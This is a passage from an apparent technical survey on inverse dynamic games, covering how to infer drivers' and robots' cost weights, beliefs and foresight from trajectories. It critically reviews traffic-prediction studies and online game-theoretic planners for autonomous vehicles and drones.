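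In the driving experiment, two simulated cars have the same target lane, and each has a belief about the other's target. These beliefs varied across 64 simulations of 15 seconds each. Correct beliefs led to a smooth lane change. Larger mistakes often led to deadlock, as each car waited for a manoeuvre the other wasn't planning. In some intermediate cases, the deadlock eventually resolved.

They then fitted one of these intermediate cases from noisy positions, using 1.5 seconds of data at a time. The level-1 and level-2 fits both gave the wrong target lanes at first but eventually gave the right ones. During the deadlock, the level-2 fit wrongly indicated that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. It recovered the second car's mistaken belief only after that car began to change lanes, and it never fully recovered the first car's belief, because beliefs no longer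 affected what the cars did once they had separated.

The simulated drivers never change their beliefs, even after seconds of contrary evidence. Real drivers would probably learn something from a deadlock. In the lane example, the driver who expected the assistant to steer $-6$ and saw it steer $-4$ would have good reason to revise that belief before the next step.

### Short foresight

People may also care less about later costs than the model assumes. In *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024) multiply each agent's cost at step $t$ by $\delta_i^t$ and estimate the discount factor $\delta_i$ along with the other parameters. At $\delta_i=1$, all steps count equally. A value well below 1 means the agent hardly considers the end of the horizon, so a short-sighted driver brakes later for a junction. Armstrong, Park and colleagues assume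 open-loop play and fit by differentiating the game, as Liu and colleagues do.

In their first test, two short-sighted simulated delivery robots cross a junction diagonally. The second uses one recorded scene from a junction in Aachen, Germany, where two pedestrians cross in front of a turning car with another car behind it. For each test, they generated 50 sequences at each of 50 levels of artificial noise and compared their method with the same fit with $\delta_i$ fixed at 1. Estimating the discount factors reduced the trajectory error by more than 33% on average.

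The robots were short-sighted, so the first result is mainly a check that the method works. The recorded scene is more relevant, but the method has four more parameters than the baseline, and the researchers measured the errors on the same scene that supplied the observations. The extra parameters should reduce the error there even if nobody was discounting.

The discount factors are also hard to determine. With the robots' goals and weights fixed at their true values, changing both discount factors together hardly affected the fit, as long as they stayed above about 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the crossing. For that test, they added a small penalty on the squared distance of each factor from 1, which assumes that agents are far-sighted. They note that an analyst could just as easily penalise far-sightedness.

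Discounting can also be mistaken for a different kind of play. In the two-step lane-offset game, let agent $i$ minimise

$$q_ix_1^2+u_{i,0}^2+\delta_i\big(q_ix_2^2+u_{i,1}^2\big).$$

The open-loop conditions become

$$u_{i,1}=-q_ix_2,\qquad u_{i,0}=-q_i(x_1+\delta_ix_2).$$

In the earlier feedback recording, the offsets are 31, 9 and 3, and each agent steers $-11$ and then $-3$. Both conditions hold exactly with $q_i=1$ and $\delta_i=2/3$. The open-loop model can fit the agents' weaker early effort only by discounting future costs, although the agents did not discount them. The estimated weight also depends on the timing convention. If the analyst discounts each offset by one more step than the input that produced it, the same recording gives $q_i=3/2$.

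Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that people probably react to what they see, and that their open-loop model may cause part of the remaining error in the Aachen scene. The delay in perceiving other cars in the Washington study is a different limitation, because it affects what drivers know rather than how far into the future they care about.

### Correlated choices

All the models so far assume that agents choose independently once they know the state. Drivers at a junction often coordinate on a cue, such as who arrived first or a wave of the hand, and the analyst's state may not include it. A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows for this. It is a joint probability distribution $p$ over everyone's actions, such that an agent whose cue points to action $a_i$ can't gain by switching to any other action $a_i'$:

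$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\big[J_i(a_i,a_{-i})-J_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\le0.$$

If the cost is linear in the weights, these conditions are also linear in the weights. The analyst can then estimate $p$ from the recorded frequencies and look for weights that satisfy the conditions.

Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, and each has these costs:

| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 |
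| Wait | 1 | 2 |

The first driver to arrive goes and the other waits, so they never collide. Each driver arrives first half the time. Neither can gain by ignoring the order of arrival, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

If the analyst doesn't know about the cue, each driver seems to go at random half the time. An independent model with these frequencies predicts that both go in a quarter of their meetings. It also misjudges the cost of a collision. A noisy chooser goes half the time only if going and waiting have equal expected costs. If the analyst knows the other three costs and writes $c$ for the collision cost, this requires

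$$\frac c2+0=\frac12+\frac22,$$

so $c=3$. The drivers seem to mind a collision less than a third as much as they do.

The correlated model avoids this error, but it hardly determines the collision cost. A driver whose cue is to wait knows that the other will go, so waiting is better for any $c\ge1$, and the data would look the same for all these values. Drivers who coordinate well rarely come near a collision, so their behavior tells the analyst little about how much they want to avoid one.

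Mehr and colleagues contrast their model, in which people choose independently, with an earlier adversarial learning method that allows correlated choices. If the correlation comes from a cue the analyst can observe, it is usually simpler to add that cue to the state, so that the independent models work again. This is easy for arrival order and harder for eye contact.

### Separating errors from preferences

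A common objection to all these models is that their extra parameters let the analyst explain any behavior. A driver who steers too little might care less about the lane, overestimate the assistant, discount the future or have made a random slip. If these explanations fit the data equally well, adding parameters for them seems to make the weights less reliable.

Assuming exact Nash play doesn't avoid this problem, because it fixes the same parameters at no noise, correct beliefs, full foresight and independent choices. This makes the estimated weights more precise but not more accurate, since any error in the fixed values carries over into the weights, including those of agents who did play as assumed.

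The explanations also make different predictions when the situation changes:

| Explanations that fit the same recording | Recording that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Driver's weight is 1 and the driver overestimates the assistant, or driver's weight is 2/3 and the belief is correct | Assistant switched off, start at 12: driver steers $-6$ or $-4.8$ |
| Feedback play without discounting, or open-loop play with $\delta_i=2/3$ | Assistant switched off, start at 15: driver first steers $-9$ or about $-8.6$ |
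| Collision cost of 3 with independent choices, or a shared cue | Joint outcomes: both drivers go in a quarter of meetings, or never |
| Weights of 1 with temperature 1, or weights of 4 with temperature 4 | None |

The first two tests require a driver who knows that the assistant is off. The second would also need precise measurements or many repetitions, because the difference is only 5%. No record of choices can distinguish the two explanations in the last row, because both imply the same policy in every situation. If the same driver is recorded both alert and distracted, the analyst can attribute the change in spread to attention, but only by assuming that the driver's preferences stayed the same.

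Repeated recordings from the same start also help identify random slips, which average out, while preferences, mistaken beliefs and discounting affect the average input. With a single recording per driver, as in many traffic datasets, a slip looks like a preference, just as steering $-3$ instead of $-4$ looked like a weight of $1/2$. Pooling many drivers reduces the effect of individual slips, but then the analyst can't distinguish noise from differences between people.

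Without separating data, a penalty that keeps the extra parameters near their Nash values at least prevents weak evidence from changing them much. The analyst should add one relaxation at a time and keep it only if it improves predictions for encounters left out of the fit, preferably ones with different partners or information. For instance, a driver's mistaken belief about one assistant should not carry over to another whose settings the driver has seen.

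## Testing a fitted game on recorded traffic

A traffic recording doesn't contain the drivers' true costs, so the analyst can only test the fitted game's predictions. These may be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the game. For example, the model may have a sensible desired speed, or the analyst may have given it each car's final position.

### What a fair test needs

The analyst must test the model on encounters that weren't used for fitting, and these should differ from the training data in a way that could expose the model's errors. In the one-step lane-offset game, a model that leaves out the assistant gives the driver a weight of $1/2$ instead of 1, yet it reproduces the driver's input exactly. It also correctly predicts an input of $-5/3$ in a new recording with the same assistant and an offset of 5. Here the error appears only when the assistant changes. If the new assistant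 has a weight of 3, the driver steers only $-1$ from the same offset, but the model still predicts $-5/3$.

If the analyst splits the data by encounter, held-out traffic usually provides new partners. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set.

Every model also needs the same information. A car that waited for another car ends up further back than one that didn't, so a model given the recorded end point already has part of the outcome it is supposed to predict.

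To measure the effect of the strategic part of a fitted game, the analyst needs to compare the game with a second version of the same model, in which each driver plans against fixed predictions of the others. This version should have its own fitted weights, since the game's weights would put it at a disadvantage. An unrelated model will also differ in its features, dynamics and number of parameters, so comparing the game with it can't isolate the effect of the strategic part.

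Finally, the analyst should check that the solver found an equilibrium. The Nash gap is the amount an agent could save by changing only its own inputs, as in the suboptimality loss, divided by the agent's cost:

$$g_i=\frac{J_i(u_i,u_{-i})-\min_{u_i'}J_i(u_i',u_{-i})}{|J_i(u_i,u_{-i})|}.$$

In the two-step lane-offset game, the gap is zero for the open-loop solution that starts from an offset of 11. In the feedback solution that starts from 31, each agent steers $-11$ and then $-3$, at a cost of 220. If the assistant's inputs are held fixed, the driver's best response is to steer $-11.4$ and then $-2.8$, at a cost of 219.6, so the gap is about 0.2%. This gap arises because the check ignores how the assistant would have reacted to the driver's change, not because the feedback solution is wrong. Strictly, the check tests for open-loop equilibrium, although both solutions pass with a tolerance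 of 1%.

### Fitting 819 vehicles in Washington

The study by Khakpour and colleagues includes all of these elements. Its recordings come from the evening rush hour at three intersections with signals and one without. The researchers extracted 412 usable cases, each of which follows one vehicle through an intersection and includes up to five other vehicles as additional players. The median case lasts 7.9 seconds. They fitted the game to 370 cases with 819 vehicles and held out the other 42, with 96 vehicles.

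They solve the feedback game by repeated linear-quadratic approximation and fit each vehicle's ten parameters by Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser adjusts one vehicle's parameters at a time and keeps a change only if it lowers the average error of the whole case. Each vehicle gets 28 trials in each of two passes, so the full fit takes about 46,000 game solutions. The error is the root-mean-square distance between predicted and recorded positions at the same instants. If the model predicts the right path for a car but one second late, the error is roughly the distance the car travels in a second.

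The fitted game has a mean error of 1.00 m. The error is 1.03 m for the independent variant, in which each vehicle plans against fixed predictions, and 1.05 m for a cooperative variant, in which the vehicles minimise the sum of their costs. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, has a mean error of 1.46 m with nine fitted parameters per vehicle.

These figures don't support any one account of how drivers interact over the others. The fit has up to ten free parameters per vehicle for about eight seconds of driving, and it also uses each vehicle's recorded end point and arrival time. All three variants can therefore reproduce nearly any ordinary crossing.

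### Predicting drivers the model has not seen

A previously unseen driver has no fitted weights, and learning them on the spot is hard because a single encounter may be too short, as Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2022) warn in *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving*. Khakpour and colleagues instead group vehicles by movement (left, right or straight on) and by whether the intersection has signals, then give each new vehicle the average parameters of its group.

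In the main comparison, every model receives the vehicles' initial states and routes, but not their end points or any later positions. The fifth model is an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns one reward function for all drivers and assumes other vehicles keep a constant velocity. The researchers divided the 370 cases into ten parts and predicted each part with parameters fitted to the other nine. The table gives the mean position errors in metres. A partner is another vehicle within 20 m that the driver is following or might conflict with.

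| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent variant | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative variant | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game is the most accurate model in every column, but its large leads are not evidence of strategic coupling. It leads inverse reinforcement learning by 0.93 m for vehicles with a partner and 0.94 m for those without, so interaction can't be the main reason. Some of this lead may come from using a separate average for each group, which improved the game's predictions by 0.13 m compared with one average for everybody. The game's lead over SUMO is larger for vehicles without a partner than for those with one.

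The comparison with the independent variant is more informative. The game's error is lower by 0.47 m for vehicles with a partner (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.65 m), but by only 0.07 m for the rest. This is the pattern to expect if the coupling helps. However, the effect is small. At the recorded vehicles' average speed of 3.2 m/s, 0.47 m is about 0.15 seconds of travel, while the total error is more than two seconds. On the held-out cases, about 90% of the squared error lies along the vehicle's path, so the model mostly gets the timing wrong.

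The game's lead over the independent variant also depends on how good the fixed predictions are. The independent variant assumes that every other vehicle drives towards its destination at its desired speed and ignores everyone else. In a queue of three cars, the last driver expects the middle car to keep going, even though it is about to brake for the first. The game corrects this mistake even if no driver tries to influence another. A stronger baseline would first predict how the others will react to one another and then hold those predictions fixed.

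The cooperative variant is a useful comparison because its predictions are also consistent with one another. It is still 0.42 m worse than the game for vehicles with a partner, which suggests that it matters whose cost each driver minimises. Together, the two comparisons support a model of self-interested drivers who expect others to react to traffic. They are weaker evidence that drivers act to make others react.

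The game also has the lowest error on the 96 held-out vehicles, at 7.42 m, compared with 7.79 m for the independent variant and 7.91 m for the cooperative one. But the researchers used these held-out cases to choose the perception delay, setting it to zero for prediction because the average delay did not help. With the average delay, the game's error would have been 7.66 m, much closer to that of the independent variant.

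In the fitted cases, including the interaction terms reduced the error for vehicles with a partner from 1.03 to 0.88 m. In the held-out cases, with group averages, the terms made no significant difference. Only 58 of the held-out vehicles have a partner, though, so the test could easily miss a small benefit.

### When the models know the end location

In a second comparison, the researchers also gave every model each vehicle's end location, but not its arrival time. Mean position errors then ranged from 4.09 to 4.41 m, with no significant differences between models. The cooperative variant had the lowest mean error, and the game ranked fourth of five. SUMO had the lowest median error, 3.28 m, compared with 4.31 m for the game.

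The models still differ in how the vehicles reach the end location. The game's speed error is 21% lower than SUMO's, and its acceleration error is 58% lower. The game has about the same speed error as inverse reinforcement learning, but its acceleration is closer to the recordings.

The first comparison is the relevant one for traffic simulation, because a simulator has a vehicle's route but not its location eight seconds ahead. If an analyst already knows the end location and wants to reconstruct the positions in between, these results give no reason to prefer a game.

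### Whether the solutions were equilibria

Khakpour and colleagues calculated the Nash gap for every player in the held-out cases. They started each new optimisation from the solution itself and from two altered versions of it, so the check might miss a better plan that involves a quite different manoeuvre. In converged solutions, 93–94% of players could not lower their cost by more than 1%. When unconverged solutions are included, the share falls to 86–89%. For plans from the independent variant, evaluated in the game, it was only 58–60%.

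The comparison between models hardly changes when the researchers keep only cases where every player's gap is below 1%. The game then outperforms the independent variant by 0.38 m, so failed solutions don't explain the result.

The median gap is below one part in a million. The check holds the other vehicles' inputs fixed, so a gap this small means the solution is also almost exactly an open-loop equilibrium for the typical player. This is partly expected, because some of these players had no partner. Even so, feedback play may have differed very little from open-loop play in many of these encounters, and the study doesn't test whether an open-loop game, which takes less computation, would have predicted them equally well.

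### Which weights the recordings determined

To find out which parameters affect the fit, the researchers set each parameter to nine values across its search range for 120 of the fitted vehicles, keeping the other parameters at their fitted values. They call a parameter unidentifiable for a vehicle if the error never rises by more than 5% or 0.05 m, whichever is larger. The last column shows how much the position error varies over the range when the model is given only the route.

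| Parameter | Vehicles for which it is not identifiable | Median range of error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on tracking the reference speed | 0% | 0.96 m |
| Weight on reaching the destination | 5% | 1.77 m |
| Weight on acceleration | 6% | 0.94 m |
| Weight on the gap to the car ahead | 21% | 1.61 m |
| Weight on final speed | 23% | 0.40 m |
| Desired speed | 37% | 6.65 m |
| Weight on steering | 50% | 0.12 m |
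| Perception delay | 50% | 0.28 m |
| Weight on avoiding conflicts | 71% | 0.06 m |
| Weight on final heading | 96% | 0.00 m |

The analyst should run this check under the same conditions as the prediction, as the example of desired speed shows. During fitting, the known end point and arrival time already determine a vehicle's average speed, so desired speed has little effect and is poorly estimated for many vehicles. In prediction, where the end point is unknown, desired speed matters more than any other parameter.

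The results for the well-determined weights are probably too optimistic, because this check doesn't refit the other parameters as a full profile would, so it misses trade-offs between weights. Even without refitting, few vehicles had a clear minimum when the model was given only the route. For the weight on tracking speed, 21% of vehicles had one.

The weight on avoiding conflicts is poorly determined because the recorded vehicles rarely came close enough to activate the conflict term. The term has the form

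$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\cdot3^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the predicted separation in metres. In the recorded crossings, the median predicted separation was 9 to 13 m. At 9 m the term is about 1% of its maximum, and at 13 m it is below 0.01%. Multiplying such a small number by 100 or by 1,000 hardly changes the predicted path.

### Testing the undetermined weights in tight encounters

Weights that have no effect on recorded crossings can still affect more dangerous ones. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time so that the two would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. This gave 93 scenarios. The game controlled both vehicles and computed a new five-second plan every half second. All parameters not listed in the table were set to group averages.

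| Setting | Scenarios with a collision | Median smallest gap | Median peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict weight 10 | 48% | $-0.15$ m | 2.54 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 100 | 43% | 0.39 m | 2.51 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 316 | 28% | 0.93 m | 2.29 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 1000 | 12% | 2.11 m | 1.86 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 1000, steering weight 100 | 12% | 2.36 m | 1.54 m/s² |
| The same, with a stiffer contact barrier | 0% | 2.18 m | 1.69 m/s² |

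With a conflict weight of 100, the vehicles collided in 43% of the scenarios. A weight of 1000 reduced this to 12%, and the vehicles also braked less sharply because they adjusted earlier. The test on recorded crossings did not reveal this difference.

The crashes result from the cost function. With a conflict weight of 100, the conflict term can add at most 50 per second to a driver's cost. A separate barrier term against contact adds about 405 per second when two vehicles overlap completely. If the driver's weight on acceleration is 100, braking at 3 m/s² adds 450 per second. Driving through the other car can therefore have a lower total cost than braking, and an accurate solver will find that plan.

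The stiffer barrier follows the vehicles' rectangular outlines instead of an ellipse and has a weight of 100,000 instead of 1,000. It removed all the collisions without causing any deadlocks. In the hardest scenario, one vehicle had to brake at the limit of 6 m/s². The barrier is a design choice rather than something inferred from human driving. The test also covered only 93 variations on 12 pairs, so even if the scenarios were independent, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%.

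The researchers recommend fitting only the weights that the recordings determine and setting the others to meet safety and comfort targets. They chose a steering weight of 100 because it gives a median peak sideways acceleration of 1.89 m/s² in turns, close to the 1.59 m/s² in the recordings. With both weights set this way, the cross-validation error fell from 7.45 to 7.29 m. That gain is half the game's lead over the independent variant, so the comparison would be worth repeating with the same adjustment made to the independent variant.

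This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but the resulting conflict weight is not an estimate of how much drivers want to avoid a collision. Estimating that would require recordings of closer encounters. The simulated scenarios have no recorded counterparts, so they don't show how people would have handled the same situations.

### One site and an average driver

All the data come from four intersections in one neighbourhood. Only 116 of the 819 fitted vehicles were at the intersection without signals, where drivers have to negotiate most. The data don't include signal phases, so an error about when a light changed looks the same as an error about when a driver chose to go. The game also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. About half the fitted vehicles were turning left, and a driver who waited for a pedestrian may appear to have a low desired speed or a strong dislike of accelerating.

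Group averages cause another problem, because the path predicted from average parameters is not the average of the paths that individual drivers would take. When the models are given only the route, they predict that held-out vehicles with average parameters travel at 3.72 m/s on average, compared with 3.20 m/s in the recordings. The predicted speeds also vary too little, with 81% of the recorded spread.

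The researchers also gave each vehicle the complete parameter set of a randomly chosen driver from its group. The average speed was 3.00 m/s, and the spread was 92% of the recorded spread. They recommend random draws for simulating a population and group averages for predicting a particular vehicle. The second recommendation is less certain, because when the end point was unknown, random draws gave a slightly lower position error than group averages (7.04 m compared with 7.43 m, not a significant difference).

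Khakpour and colleagues conclude that the drivers in their data are best described as anticipating one another while pursuing their own objectives. This is compatible with their view that the equilibrium is only a computational device. A model can predict well by assuming that drivers' plans fit together, even if the drivers coordinate through habit, priority rules and eye contact.

### Earlier tests on merges and left turns

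Geiger and Straehle's *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers* (2020) trains a game on highway merges. A neural network estimates the drivers' preferences from their recent movements, and a game solver uses those preferences to predict trajectories. The solver finds a separate local equilibrium for each merging order and time, and another network estimates how likely each equilibrium is. The estimated preferences therefore don't have to account for which car went first.

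Geiger and Straehle fitted and tested their game on only 48 merges, 25 from the German highD dataset and 23 from their own recordings. In four-fold cross-validation, the game's mean absolute error over seven seconds was 3.6 m on highD, compared with 5.0 and 5.2 m for two neural predictors. On their own recordings, all three had errors between 3.6 and 3.7 m. Keeping each driver's desired speed near their recent speed, without changing the strategic part of the game, reduced its errors to 2.9 m on highD and 3.2 m on their own recordings. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that such small datasets limit the significance of their results.

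The form of their game also makes it hard to distinguish self-interest from cooperation. Both drivers' utilities include the same term for the distance between them, and all their other terms concern only their own driving. The equilibria are then local maxima of the shared term plus both drivers' own terms. Two cooperating drivers would maximise the sum of their utilities, which counts the shared term twice. A cooperative model with half the weight on distance therefore makes the same predictions, so fitting the weights can't show which model is right.

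*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies left turns across oncoming traffic, using drone video of two intersections in Florida. The turning driver chooses among three accelerations and the oncoming driver among five. The model is a quantal response equilibrium, the version of noisy choice for games with a finite list of actions. Each driver's consistency can vary with the distance to the conflict point. In the test data, the model matched 78.8% of the turning drivers' choices and 78.5% of the oncoming drivers'.

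That result is less convincing than it seems. The 819 data points are video frames, not drivers, and frames from one encounter may appear in both the training and test data. The researchers also kept the model from the stage of training with the highest test accuracy, so the test data influenced the choice of model. The weights on safety, efficiency and traffic rules can also differ for each of the 15 combinations of actions, so the model can represent many patterns of choice without explaining them.

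Lian and colleagues compared their model with Nash play only in simulation. Their model took an average of 9.11 seconds to complete an encounter and Nash play took 10.20, but finishing sooner doesn't show that the model drives more like a person. In the same 1,000 simulations, the fitted model had 19 collisions, Nash play had 23, and the noisy model with its initial, unfitted parameters had 15.

### Estimating how much drivers care about others

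Schwarting and co-authors (2019) brought social value orientation, a measure from psychology, into robotics. It describes how a person weighs their own outcome against someone else's. In terms of costs, agent 1 minimises

$$\cos\varphi\,J_1+\sin\varphi\,J_2,$$

where an angle $\varphi$ of zero is purely selfish and $45^\circ$ gives both costs equal weight. According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), Schwarting and co-authors inferred drivers' degree of cooperation from recorded highway merges and left turns, then used the predicted human trajectories to plan an automated car's path. The idea fits a familiar situation. In an example from *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023), a selfish highway driver keeps a constant speed when a car wants to merge, while a prosocial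 one with the same personal preferences slows down or changes lanes.

The difficulty is separating care for others from the driver's own preferences. In the one-step lane-offset game, both agents want a small offset. If the driver's angle is $\varphi$, the condition for the driver's best choice is

$$(q_1+q_2\tan\varphi)\,x_1=-u_1.$$

Suppose the car starts at 4, the driver steers $-2$, the assistant steers $-1$, and the car ends at 1. The assistant is selfish and has a weight of 1. The driver could be selfish with a weight of 2, or have a weight of 1 and care about the assistant's cost as much as their own. With the assistant switched off, the selfish driver would steer $-8/3$ from the same start, and the other driver would steer $-2$. In traffic, the analyst could first estimate drivers' own weights from stretches where they are alone, then keep those weights fixed while estimating the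 angle.

Success at a driving task doesn't replace this kind of test. The controller in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) estimates other drivers' willingness to cooperate, and it completed all 75 of its test merges based on highD recordings. A cautious controller might have completed them all even if its estimates were wrong.

### Whether one kind of game fits every encounter

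These tests apply one kind of game to every encounter in the data. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined the assumption that one kind fits them all, using 11,879 interactions from six trajectory datasets. For each pair of vehicles, they looked for times when a vehicle's speed departed from what its route alone would suggest. They call the departures concurrent if they fall within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential if one vehicle's clearly comes first.

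Of the merges from the INTERACTION dataset, 59% were concurrent and 37% sequential. For vehicles on conflicting paths in the same dataset, 44% of interactions were concurrent and 49% sequential. Sequential interactions more often had a stable order than an alternating one. The researchers conclude that simultaneous and leader-follower games suit different encounters.

However, we can't identify the game from timing alone. Two drivers in a Nash equilibrium may start braking at different times because one is further from the junction, and a driver who changes speed first may not have considered the other driver. The researchers found that one vehicle often showed no measurable response to an earlier change by the other. A more direct test would fit both kinds of game and compare their held-out errors separately for concurrent and sequential encounters. If the leader-follower game predicted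 better only in the sequential encounters, that would be evidence for using different games in different encounters.

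## Planning with inferred costs

A robot in traffic has to estimate people's cost weights from the last second or so of their movement and act on the estimate at once, because it can't wait for a complete recording. Errors in the weights make its predictions worse and also change what it does, and the people around it react to that.

### The online loop

An adaptive planner repeats four steps, usually ten or more times a second:

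1. Observe the others, add the observation to a short buffer and drop the oldest one.
2. Adjust the estimated weights so that the game's predicted trajectory fits the buffer better.
3. Solve the game from the current state with these weights. The solution contains the robot's plan and a prediction for everyone else.
4. Carry out the first input of the plan, then start again.

Suppose the assistant in the lane-offset game plans one step ahead. It knows that its own weight is 1 but wrongly guesses that the driver's is 0. The driver's weight is actually 1, and the driver knows both weights. From an offset of 18, the assistant expects the driver not to steer, so it steers $-9$. The driver expects both agents to steer equally and steers $-6$, so the car ends at 3. In this game, a driver with weight $q$ steers $-18q/(2+q)$ from an offset of 18. The assistant sets this equal to the observed $-6$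 and finds $q=1$. From 3, both agents now steer $-1$ and the car reaches 1.

The result depends on how the assistant makes the update. The recorded step was not an equilibrium for the true weights, because the assistant had acted on a wrong guess. If the assistant takes its own $-9$ as given and applies the residual condition, it infers a weight of $6/3=2$ for the driver. Better sensors would not have prevented this error, but it shrinks when the assistant repeats the update at later steps, which gives 0.8 and then about 1.08.

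The robot often acts on an unfinished fit because time is limited. In the 2022 planner by Liu and colleagues, the buffer and the planning horizon each cover ten steps of 0.1 seconds. Each fit starts from the previous estimate and stops when the parameters barely change, or after 30 updates. The limit on updates matters most when another driver suddenly changes lanes, because the old estimate is then a poor starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest running the inference in the background, at a lower rate than the control.

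The drone planner by Chen and colleagues instead solves the game first, using the weights from the previous time step, and then updates them. The plan doesn't have to wait for the new estimate, but it uses slightly older weights. The delay was 50 milliseconds on the real drone, which replanned 20 times a second.

### How the robot's driving affects what it learns

A robot's own driving affects what it can learn about other drivers' preferences. In *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot on a single-lane road with a human driver behind it. The follower's preferred speed was usually near 6 or near 14 m/s. If the robot drives at 16 m/s, the follower settles at the preferred speed, so the robot can observe it. If the robot drives at 4 m/s, both kinds of driver have to follow at 4 m/s, and the robot learns only that they would like to go faster.

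The robot could speed up to learn more about the other driver. But a planner that only minimises expected cost under its current beliefs leaves out the value of that information, so the robot learns about the driver only as a side effect of its other actions. Planners in which a leader deliberately probes a follower do include this value, and Liu and colleagues leave adding it to their planner for future work.

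### Closed-loop results in simulation

In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the robot and the other agents react to what it does. *LUCIDGames* (2020), an early planner of this kind, passes the estimates from its Kalman filter to a game solver and keeps the robot's planned path outside ellipses that represent the remaining uncertainty. It ran at 40 updates a second on driving scenarios, and the paper reports better performance than existing game-theoretic planners and planners that predict first and then plan.

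The 2022 study compares planners in more detail on its simulated ramp merge, with 100 trials for each number of cars. Besides the two fits described earlier, with and without inequality constraints, Liu and colleagues tested two simpler planners. One solves the game but assumes that everyone prefers the lane and speed they started with. The other predicts that the other cars will keep a constant velocity and plans around them. The first two figures in each row count events over the 100 trials with seven cars.

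| Planner | Collisions | Failed solves | Robot's average cost | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, fit with inequalities | 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.89 m |
| Game, fit without inequalities | 7 | 22 | 3.11 | 2.01 m |
| Game, preferences fixed at the start | 8 | 8 | 6.60 | 8.18 m |
| Constant velocity | 43 | 848 | 8.41 | 3.07 m |

With three cars, none of the three game planners had a collision, while the constant-velocity planner had 28. The game planner with fixed preferences had far fewer collisions than the constant-velocity planner even though it predicted the other cars much less accurately. A planner that models other cars as making room can find a way into dense traffic, whereas one that treats them as moving obstacles often finds no plan.

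However, the test favours this expectation because the simulated drivers also solve a game, using the true preferences, and so do make room. The results show what a game planner gains if its model of people is right, but not how well it does if people are less willing to make room.

In Chen and colleagues' drone simulations, the target knows the drone's cost function and plans its escape with its own game solver. The drone caught the target in every simulation, taking 9.3 seconds on average. A drone that assumed the target would move at constant velocity caught it in 58% of simulations, and one that simply steered towards the target never caught it. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of trials.

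### Replayed traffic and real robots

A replay test puts the robot into recorded traffic. For example, the merging controller completed 75 merges in tests based on highD recordings. If the cars keep to their recorded paths, their starting positions and speeds are realistic, but no driver reacts to the robot. A driver who would have braked for it drives on, so a planner that relies on cooperation may crash where it would have been safe in real traffic. The planner can also look safe because a recorded driver happened to brake for somebody else. Replay therefore tests perception and caution better than it tests interaction. Liu and colleagues name large datasets of real driving as a next step for their 2022 planner.

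In hardware tests, a small wheeled robot followed first another robot and then a person, without knowing where either was going. It inferred their goals and avoided collisions, and each planning step took 0.035 seconds on average. The two demonstrations ran at up to 0.8 m/s and included no comparison with another planner, so they show that the inference and planning loop runs on a real robot but give little evidence about how safe it is.

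The real drone caught its target in all five attempts and carried it to a set place, but five attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 55%. The target was a ground robot moving at no more than 0.25 m/s, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions. Chen and colleagues also had to retune the inference for the real system. The estimated weights settled within 4 seconds. After that, the predictions were about as accurate as those made with the target's true weights.

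Unlike in the simulations, the ground robot in this experiment couldn't follow its own plan exactly. At about 12 seconds the robot was late, which left the drone ahead of it, and the next updates brought the drone back. This is encouraging for small execution errors, but it is weaker evidence about human behaviour because the robot was still trying to carry out an equilibrium.

*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* also combines simulations with experiments on several robots, covering navigation, ramp merging and exchanging positions. It reports improvements over existing methods in inferring intentions and planning. As with the drone, the other agents in the hardware tests were robots.

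### Why a single estimate can be unsafe

A car approaches a junction and will either go straight on or turn left across the robot's path. Until it starts to turn, its movement looks almost the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues calculated how well different goals explained the car's movement in this situation and found a large region of goals that fit about equally well. The maximum-likelihood fit returns only one goal, and it repeatedly placed that goal straight ahead of the car, so the robot drove into the junction and collided with the car when the car turned.

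The fit itself was good, since the car's movement was consistent with going straight on. The mistake was to plan as if nothing else were possible. The junction costs from earlier show how much this can matter. Going costs the robot 10 if the other car crosses its path and 0 if it doesn't, while waiting costs 1 and 2. If the other car crosses with probability $p$, going is better only when

$$10p<p+2(1-p),$$

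which means that $p$ is below $2/11$, or about 18%. At even odds, going has an expected cost of 5 and waiting 1.5. A planner that settles on "straight on" will go anyway.

*LUCIDGames* represents uncertainty with a single-peaked belief, which can't keep two possible goals separate. An ellipse large enough to cover the paths to both goals may block the robot's way through the junction.

### The posterior over the weights

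Bayesian inverse games keep a probability for every set of weights. If $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the distribution of weights before any observation, then the posterior after observing $y$ is

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(y\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

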